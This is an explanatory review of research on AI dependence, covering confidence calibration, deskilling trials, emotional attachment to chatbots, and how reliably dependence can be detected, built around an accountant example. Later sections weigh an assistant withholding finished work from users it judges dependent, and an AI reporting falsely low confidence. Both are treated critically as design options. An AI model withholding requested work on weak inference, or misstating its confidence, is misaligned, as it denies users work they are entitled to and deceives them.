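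During the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. It stayed closer in the third stage, after the AI was removed, although their accuracy had not changed. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect, and confidence in the last stage was then not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each person's answers into bands by stated confidence:

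calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |share correct − average confidence|

If someone is 60% confident in half their answers and gets 60% of those right, and is 90% confident in the other half and gets 70% of those right, their calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. Moving towards it improved calibration for the 25 who were more confident than the AI. Before participants encountered the AI, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards there was no detectable link between accuracy and confidence.

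When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice. A confident AI can therefore make people trust themselves too much, so they use its advice too little. The study had no comparison group that never saw an AI, so practice may account for some of the rise in confidence. The AI was also a simple statistical model that displayed a number, and a chatbot that sounds sure of itself might have a different effect.

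Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with a less confident AI. But if the assistant's real estimate is 80% and it tells the accountant 60%, it is misinforming her for her own good, and she would have reason to distrust every later figure. The assistant could avoid this problem by giving her feedback on her own accuracy. It could occasionally ask for her answer and how sure she is before giving its own, as these experiments did, and later show her how often she was right. This would measure her calibration directly, but it would sometimes interrupt her and would work only for questions whose answers someone eventually checks.

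### Does help from AI weaken skill?

If help makes a user less able, the same self-confidence that was justified in week 1 can later be excessive. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI help has this effect on ability in three randomised trials with 1,222 people. One group solved fraction or reading problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

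| | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. The second trial used a pretest without AI to fix this, and the gap in solved problems shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in the second trial could easily be due to chance.

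In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had scored similarly on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect motivation. The results show that getting ready-made answers is a poor way to practice. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the results can't show whether months of use erode an existing skill.

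Other trials found opposite effects on learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both studies, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work, though again participants chose their own approach. What the accountant asks for is probably a better warning sign than how often she asks.

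People may not notice when AI help hasn't improved their skills. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had played a board game with AI help rated their success in a later unassisted round higher than people who never had help, but did not play reliably better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI systematically overestimated what they could then do alone. An assistant that judged the accountant's skill by the work they produced together would overestimate it in the same way.

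However, the evidence that AI use worsens self-assessment is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier studies that language models can improve people's output while making them worse judges of their own ability. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial with 704 people, found no significant difference in how well its groups predicted their scores on a six-question test. People with ordinary AI access underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions on average, and people without AI by 0.93. Feedback meant to improve self-monitoring didn't make predictions significantly more accurate either.

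### Do users dislike being made to think?

A common objection is that users will abandon an assistant that withholds answers or argues against itself. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work that found a trade-off between how well people performed with a form of help and how much they liked it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students can mistake a smooth explanation for understanding, so the same features can lead them to rate an assistant more highly and learn less from it.

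The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues did not reproduce the trade-off. In the first, people with a low need for cognition enjoyed the task more when they learned more, though the second did not confirm this for how much they felt they had learned. Each group also trusted the policy that served it best more than constant recommendations. The accuracy policy mostly withheld help that would have been wrong, so its users lost little. The accountant would lose more if an assistant withheld a correct loan schedule so that she could practise.

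Users' sense of progress is a weak guide to whether that is worthwhile. In the second experiment, people with a high need for cognition believed they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly. Most participants were paid for a single short session and had no other assistant to turn to, so their ratings can't show whether someone with a deadline would keep using a system that made them answer first.

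## How is dependence on an AI system measured over weeks and months?

A single experimental session can show whether someone accepts a wrong answer, but dependence takes months to develop and is easiest to see when the system is gone. Researchers have run trials of up to five weeks, searched users' conversations for warning signs, and studied what people wrote when a company changed a chatbot they were attached to. Most of this work concerns emotional dependence on a companion. Much less of it examines cases like the accountant who can no longer do part of her job alone.

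### Use, attachment and dependence

Dependence on an AI system shows in how a person copes without it, which distinguishes it from heavy use and attachment. Heavy use means long or frequent sessions, and it can be harmless. A translator might work with a chatbot all day and switch to a competitor's without regret. Attachment is an emotional bond with the system. An accountant could depend on her assistant without being fond of it, and someone else could be fond of an AI companion they talk to once a week.

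Attachment can grow without dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises a five-week trial by Chandra and others with 149 people. One group talked with a chatbot about personal matters every day, and the other used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, rate the two separately:

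| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user deals with the system only to get tasks done | The system is one resource among many |
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but the user's self-worth doesn't depend on them | Habitual checking or some discomfort without the system, but the user functions normally |
| Moderate | A strong bond that substitutes for other relationships | Difficulty functioning, and distress when the system is unavailable |
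| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the system | The user cannot function without the system |

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire, LLM-D12, that scores practical dependence on AI for tasks (instrumental dependency) separately from emotional dependence (relational dependency). The accountant would presumably score high on instrumental dependency and low on relational dependency, and a single total would not show this difference.

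Nguyen and colleagues also explain why emotional overreliance is harder to define. A person relies too much on factual advice if they accept a wrong answer, but comfort can't be wrong in the same way, and any limit on how much comfort a person may take from a machine would be arbitrary. The researchers therefore look for reliance that has become compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy.

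### People who call themselves dependent

Existing questionnaires may miss practical dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Of the 290, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet on average those 74 disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence. Their median response to a statement about emotional dependence was the lowest possible, the same as the other respondents'. Their median response to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was only 2 out of 4.

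Their own accounts were mostly about work and decisions. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything and letting it do their coursework or make their choices. One programmer had moved from writing code to reviewing it and noticed their coding skill fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

Calling oneself dependent isn't a validated measure either, and some of these people may have meant only that they use chatbots a lot. They typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups. By month eight, the accountant might well call herself dependent but still get a normal score on an existing questionnaire about longing and distress.

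### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally expressive one. They also randomly assigned people to talk about anything, a set personal topic or a set impersonal topic. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average after one week was 1.45, so most people showed little dependence.

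For each outcome, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

score at week 4 = a × starting score + effect of assigned condition + b × daily time + adjustments for age and gender

Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, but they chose their own daily time beyond the five-minute minimum. People who spent more time with the chatbot scored higher on dependence (b = 0.10), problematic use (0.04) and loneliness (0.03), and they socialised less (−0.05). These are correlations, so time with a chatbot may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk to it for longer. Guingrich and Graziano also point out that most of the effects in the trial are small.

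At the same daily usage time, people who had the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than people who typed, and those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. However, the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for typing. If longer use increases dependence, adjusting for time leaves out that harm, and the full effect of giving someone the expressive voice could be less favourable than −0.11.

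Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

### Loneliness, disclosure and the direction of cause

Following the same people for longer can show which change came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study with measurements four months apart. Lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and such use tended to precede more loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not precede lower connection. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions.

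*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examines people who confide in AI companions. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), used a survey of 1,131 users, along with 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 participants. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. People who sought companionship this way had lower well-being, particularly if they used the chatbot intensively, disclosed a lot to it and lacked strong support from other people.

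Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a possible harm of companions. The data fit that explanation, but unhappy people also have more to confide, and a survey of existing users can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Wanting it more, liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided this problem by randomising how the chatbot behaved. They used Llama 3.1 70B, whose internal workings researchers can modify. Inside the model they identified a pattern of activity that goes with seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added a multiple of that pattern while the model was writing:

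adjusted activity = original activity + λ × relationship-seeking pattern

The model was very warm at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. This let the researchers set a dose, as in a drug trial, that participants could not easily override with instructions.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

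Research on addiction distinguishes liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after each session. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 11 points higher in the first session | Gap shrank to 4 points by session 20 |
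| How helpful it was | No significant difference | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

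Liking clearly fell, but wanting grew only modestly. The difference in sadness between the warmest and coldest versions widened by about 1.2 points a week, or nearly 4 points from the first week to the fourth, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A measure of dependence should capture distress at losing the system, but one jump at the end is weaker evidence of a steady build-up than a rise across all four weeks would be.

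The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. If the groups depend only on whether each trend rises or falls, random variation would put some people in every group, so the 23.0% should not be read as the share of users who became dependent.

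The dependency pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who got a warm version than among those who got a cold one, or about one extra case for every 23 people. When warm behaviour was combined with emotional conversations, the difference was about 9 points, or one extra case for every 11 people.

Attachment peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral.

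In Kirk and colleagues' study, the topic of conversation affected some outcomes more than the model's manner did. Emotional conversations raised reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while warmth raised it by 2.7 points. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people given personal topics, but their comparison group could talk about anything, including their feelings.

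Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed it. Warm versions without memory also seemed more personalised than cold ones. Removing the memory to prevent attachment might therefore achieve little if the assistant stayed as warm.

A month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with a month of cold conversation. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was a little better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took time from something more useful, but they did not randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them.

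### Replika against word games

To compare a chatbot with another daily pastime, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

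Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika group said they had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing the word games. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot was not more habit-forming than the games. This is a useful check on the results from Kirk and colleagues, who asked people about their intentions. Many people who say they would miss a chatbot may not use it again once they are no longer paid to.

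The trial can't rule out modest effects on well-being because, with fewer than 80 people in each group, it would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Unlike most Replika users, the participants had not sought out a companion. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, mostly for the better. This is only a correlation, and the same people showed no corresponding change on the separate scale of social health.

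### When the system changes

Taking a system away from someone who depends on it would test that dependence directly, but it could also hurt them. Companies sometimes make similar changes for their own reasons. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and others used 54,861 Reddit posts to study two such cases. In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its bots from taking part in erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor.

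In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These percentages count posts, and people who are upset about a change may post more than people who don't mind it. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are also unlikely to be typical. The study can't show how many users suffered, but it shows a form of harm that surveys during normal use would miss. Someone may be content with a companion for years and become distressed only when the company alters it.

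### Signs of dependence in transcripts

Developers can't survey users every week, so they would like to detect dependence from what users write. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that were only role-play. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Three to five people labelled each conversation, and a label counted if a majority agreed on it.

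At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of all the flagged messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. The 63.2% figure largely reflects one of the mildest behaviours on the list, treating the AI as a real companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. This appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. Turning to the AI for comfort, which the researchers label emotional dependence, appeared in 16 conversations, or 14% of the total.

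It is often unclear whether the chatbot caused the harm. One user wrote that venting to an AI made her sad because it felt as if she had no one else. The chatbot may have deepened her isolation or merely reminded her of it. The list of harms also includes dependency itself, so there is some overlap between the behaviours and the harms by definition.

The researchers then used three openly available language models to detect each behaviour. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. They chose the best combination for each behaviour and reported its score on the same conversations, which inflates the scores. One message in five in the test sets contained the target behaviour. That share is much lower in ordinary use, so false alarms would be more common there.

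The models never detected the other two behaviours, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. These are arguably the closest to dependence, but human readers had found only five examples of one and a single example of the other. Compulsive return is also hard to detect without a record of when someone comes back. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours.

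### How common is it?

Users of companion apps are looking for company, so their conversations are a poor guide to conversations with general assistants. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using the levels set out earlier. They treated attachment and dependency as factors that make a conversation more likely to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Severe attachment and severe dependency each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Both were rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300.

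In validation tests, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones. A single conversation also gives little evidence of a lasting condition. The method could flag someone who writes that they can't get through the day without Claude, but not the accountant, who just pastes in her manager's next request.

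OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, and accepted some false positives to catch more real cases.

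OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut undesirable responses in this area by about 80%. That figure measures ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI did not report whether users became less attached.

The published rates differ enormously, mainly because researchers have counted different things:

| Study | What the rate is a share of | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Donated companion conversations | Any of 14 behaviours | 63.2% |
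| Nguyen and colleagues | The same conversations | Observable harm | 10.5% |
| Milton and colleagues | Young adults who use chatbots weekly | Calling oneself dependent | 26% |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults in a four-week trial | Wanting rose while liking fell | 23.0% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in one week | Severe dependency | Between 0.01% and about 0.3% |

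None of these is an estimate of how many people are dependent in the full sense. The rates from OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the most useful for comparing one month with the next, if the companies keep their definitions fixed. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Personal use of chatbots is far more common than these warning signs. Boles cites polling from 2026 in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for things like relationship advice or social connection.

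### Is it addiction?

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers conclude that the studies show neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement instead, and accept that bonds with robots and chatbots can mean a great deal to people.

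The trials mostly weigh against calling dependence on AI an addiction. People with severe dependence keep pursuing something that harms them, but Kirk and colleagues found no such harm on average. They think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. Most people in the Replika trial stopped using it. Milton and colleagues also warn that scales borrowed from substance-use research can make ordinary habits look like illness.

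However, trials with ordinary volunteers are badly suited to finding a rare disorder. If 0.15% of people were affected, as in OpenAI's estimate, a sample of 981 would include one or two of them, and their scores would barely change the average. The lack of evidence for addiction in such trials is therefore reassuring about typical users, but we can infer little from it about the most vulnerable. The objection also doesn't apply to practical dependence. The accountant doesn't crave her assistant, but she would still be unable to explain the cash balance in a meeting.

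### Beyond five weeks

None of these trials had people use a chatbot for more than five weeks. The diary-companion trial described earlier lasted four months, but it varied the system's memory from session to session and measured satisfaction. Guingrich and Graziano mention a 12-week study of 28 new Replika users, but it did not use random assignment. This evidence includes no trial that randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for a year, and no long trial that tested whether people could still do their work after losing the assistant.

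Such a trial would be hard to run. People assigned to avoid chatbots could still open one on their phones, and those who disliked their assigned system would be most likely to drop out. An ethics board might also hesitate to let researchers assign people to use a system for a year if the researchers suspect it causes dependence.

Giving everyone a chatbot and varying its behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did, would avoid the first problem. An accounting firm could give half its staff an assistant that delivers finished models and the other half one that asks them to build the first few rows. Every three months, both groups would build a loan schedule with the assistant switched off. Comparing their work would show whether one design weakens skills more than the other, and nobody would have to work without help for long. But developers might replace the assistant several times within the year,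 so the firm would have measured the effects of a product it no longer used.

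## Are these estimates reliable enough to act on for one person?

An assistant deciding how to answer one accountant tonight needs an estimate that is right about her. That is a much stricter requirement than a firm faces when it compares two assistants across its staff, because the firm needs only averages.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if the same input gets the same score every time, and valid if the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

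The dependency index proposed in *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* has a similar problem:

dependency index = (questions / statements) × ln(turns in the session)

Requests count as questions, and the number of statements counts as at least 1, so two programs that count the same way will always agree. If the accountant sends 15 questions and 5 statements in week 1 while learning to build a loan schedule, and each message is a turn, her index is (15 ÷ 5) × ln 20, or about 9. By month eight she pastes in one request and leaves. Her index is now 0, the minimum, because ln 1 = 0, even though she has become dependent. Sharma and colleagues avoided this mistake by telling their classifier that even very long, intensive conversations don't indicate dependency without other evidence.

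### Rating the same call four times

Most estimates of a user's state come from a language model's judgement, which can vary between runs. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) measured this variation. They divided 15 calls to a contact centre into 552 segments and had three models rate each segment four times on up to 213 metrics, from word counts to emotional states. The models received the same recordings, transcripts and instructions each time.

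The researchers compared the ratings using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is close to 1 when scores differ between segments but hardly at all between repeats, and close to 0 when repeats of one segment differ as much as different segments do. They calculated it for a single rating and for the average of all k repeats:

single-rating ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

averaged ICC = (B − W) / B

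B is the variation between segments, and W is the variation between repeats of the same segment. If B is 10, W is 2 and each segment has four ratings (k = 4), a single rating has an ICC of 0.5. The average of the four has an ICC of 0.8 because random errors partly cancel. The researchers called values below 0.5 poor, values from 0.5 moderate, from 0.75 good and from 0.9 excellent.

Only 31 of the 213 metrics were excellent in all three models on a single rating. Averaging raised the number to 89, but a live assistant would have to rate every message four times to benefit. These examples show the single-rating ICC:

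| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Number of questions | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| How pleasant the emotion is | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| Change in pleasantness since the last turn | 0.052 | −0.032 | 0.254 |
| Average response time | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.845 |
| Extraversion | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.999 |

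Most of the metrics that passed were counts or lengths of things like words, turns and questions, which ordinary software can measure without a language model. A few judgements also passed, including the risk that a call would escalate. The models were fairly consistent about how pleasant an emotion was but not about how it had changed since the last turn, and a system that tracks a user's state most needs to detect change. A difference between two scores contains the errors of both, and the real change from one turn to the next may be small.

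Switching models could change how repeatable a metric was. Response time was almost pure noise in Gemini 2.0 but almost perfectly repeatable in Gemini 2.5, while extraversion became less repeatable. Only nine of the 31 metrics that passed had nearly the same values in every pair of models, so a threshold that a developer set for one model could flag different users after an upgrade.

The figure is 31 partly because a metric had to be excellent in all three models to count. A product normally uses one model at a time, and individually the models had 46, 126 and 88 excellent metrics. The models are also old now, and the sample was only 52 minutes of calls. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a developer would have to repeat the test after each upgrade to find out.

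### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Krzemińska and colleagues tested only reliability. A model that timed pauses wrongly in the same way on every run would still have scored near 1.

In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on AI, each containing both free text and survey answers. A language model rated the concern about AI in each text five times. Its ratings were highly consistent, with ICCs above 0.99, but correlated at only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same respondents' survey answers. The errors also depended on who was writing, as business associations sounded much more worried in their texts than in the survey. Public lobbying is an extreme case, because organisations write for an audience. The model was also rating how prominent a concern was in the text, while the survey asked how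 strong it was.

Private conversations give better results for some states. In the 14-day trial of an emotional-support companion reported in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, 19 people rated their own feelings in 1,093 sessions. The system's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.67 for how pleasant the person felt but at only 0.24 for arousal, or how worked up they were. Eight participants said it recognised the kind of emotion but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." An assistant with the same weakness might be able to tell that the accountant is unhappy with her spreadsheet but not whether she is annoyed or panicking.

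### Sound for the group, useless for one user

Suppose a load score from 0 to 100 has a typical random error of 20 points. Averaging over 10,000 users shrinks that error to 0.2 points, so a developer could detect that a redesign had lowered average load by one point. But the score could not show whether an accountant rated at 60 was really at 40 or 80.

More data from other people won't necessarily solve this, because a pattern found by comparing people may not hold within one person over time. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* gives the example of cortisol, a stress hormone. People with mood disorders have higher levels on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes similar findings about fear and avoidance. Comparisons between people showed only positive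 links, but some individuals showed no link, and a few seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

Language can have the same problem. *The relationship between linguistic expression and symptoms of depression* (2018) followed bloggers for 32 weeks. Features of their writing correlated with symptoms of depression and anxiety across the group, but not significantly within individuals. Some participants missed assessments, so the study may have had too little data to detect links within individuals. Still, even if short messages mean tiredness in most users, it would be risky to assume they mean the same in the accountant.

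### False alarms among a million users

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, which would be 1,500 people in a million. Suppose a company checks a million users with a detector that flags 90% of those people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

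| Rule for acting | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Two flags, with independent errors | 1,215 | About 100 | 92% |
| Two flags, with a fifth of the false alarms recurring every time | 1,215 | About 2,060 | 37% |

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected users, but there are 998,500 of them, so about 10,000 people are flagged by mistake. Requiring a second flag seems to solve the problem, because 92% of the users flagged twice would be true cases, although the detector would then miss 19% of true cases instead of 10%. But the 92% figure assumes that the second error is independent of the first.

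Errors about the same person usually have a lasting cause. A novelist who drafts love letters with the assistant will probably trigger the detector again next week, and so will someone who often jokes that they couldn't live without the assistant. In the table's last row, a fifth of the users wrongly flagged the first time have a habit like this, which is enough to reduce the share of correct flags to 37%.

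A language model can repeat the same error when it checks a conversation several times, as an audit of a mental-health chatbot shows. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had a model check each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and counted it as flagged if at least three checks agreed. Clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations found six real cases. The model had flagged all six, but also five of the other 594, so only 55% of its flags were correct. Even if each check independently had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless conversation, three or more would do so in only about one conversation in 2,000. The actual rate was about one in 119. Errors about the same person in different weeks might overlap less than errors in repeated checks of one conversation.

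The same arithmetic applies to published accuracy figures. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of a filter's suicide flags were correct, in a test set where roughly 14% of the cases were real. If the filter were equally accurate for a condition affecting 0.15% of users, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

### Measuring people changes them

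People behave differently when they know an AI is assessing them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied 13,342 participants, mostly in the context of applying for a job or a college place. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human, because they believed that AI values analysis. The differences were modest, such as 5.85 against 5.60 on a seven-point scale. Most chatbot users have less reason to impress than applicants do, but an accountant who learned that her assistant withholds finished work from users who seem dependent would have a reason to sound independent.

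Expecting to be assessed by an AI can change the signals a system uses to estimate a person's state. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people who expected ChatGPT to evaluate their captions wrote an average of 251 characters in 85 seconds, while those who expected a human wrote 229 characters in 94 seconds. Message length and response time are among the signals proposed for estimating cognitive load from a transcript, so a system could mistake a reaction to being assessed for a change in load.

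Users also adjust to a system's mistakes. In the emotional-support trial, nine of the 19 participants changed how they wrote to suit the companion. One toned down her wording because the companion exaggerated her feelings, and another began naming her emotions outright because it had underestimated them. A system calibrated on these participants' messages from the first week could have been miscalibrated by the second.

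The system's replies can change the state as well. When participants in that trial began a session in a low mood, they rated their mood 1.3 points higher after the companion's guidance. The trial had no comparison group, and some of them would probably have felt better anyway. Whatever the cause, the estimate from the start of the session was out of date by the end.

The system may influence even what the user writes. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Judging the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work, yet the writers felt in full control and did not notice the AI's influence. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly concluded that the accountant was tired and shortened its replies, she might write less in return, and the assistant could take this as further evidence of tiredness. A developer could check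 for this by randomly leaving the style unchanged in some cases and comparing what users do next.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak estimate can still be useful if acting on it costs little when it is wrong. If p is the chance that a flag is correct, a response is worthwhile when

p × benefit to an affected user > (1 − p) × harm to an unaffected user

When only 12% of flags are correct, there are about 7.4 false flags for every correct one, so acting on them is worthwhile only if a correct flag does more than 7.4 times as much good as a false one does harm. An unobtrusive link to a helpline might meet that standard, but locking someone out of their account almost certainly would not. The harm from missed cases matters too. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) points out that failing to detect fear or sadness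 can be more serious in mental-health support than elsewhere. Stamatis and colleagues accepted many false flags because the flags went to clinicians, not users.

For the accountant, one ambiguous sign would justify no more than a question, such as whether she wants the short version. Several signs in one evening could justify a mild change of style that she can reverse, such as giving one step at a time. Declining to hand over a finished schedule would need much stronger evidence, ideally a pattern over several weeks that she has confirmed. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend responding gradually to recurring patterns of emotional overreliance instead of reacting to isolated signals.

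Asking questions also has drawbacks. In rules quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI says its assistant should weigh them against the consequences of a wrong assumption. When a question would be trivial, OpenAI suggests that the assistant state its assumption and let the user correct it. For example, it could tell the accountant that it is keeping the answer brief and will expand any part she wants.

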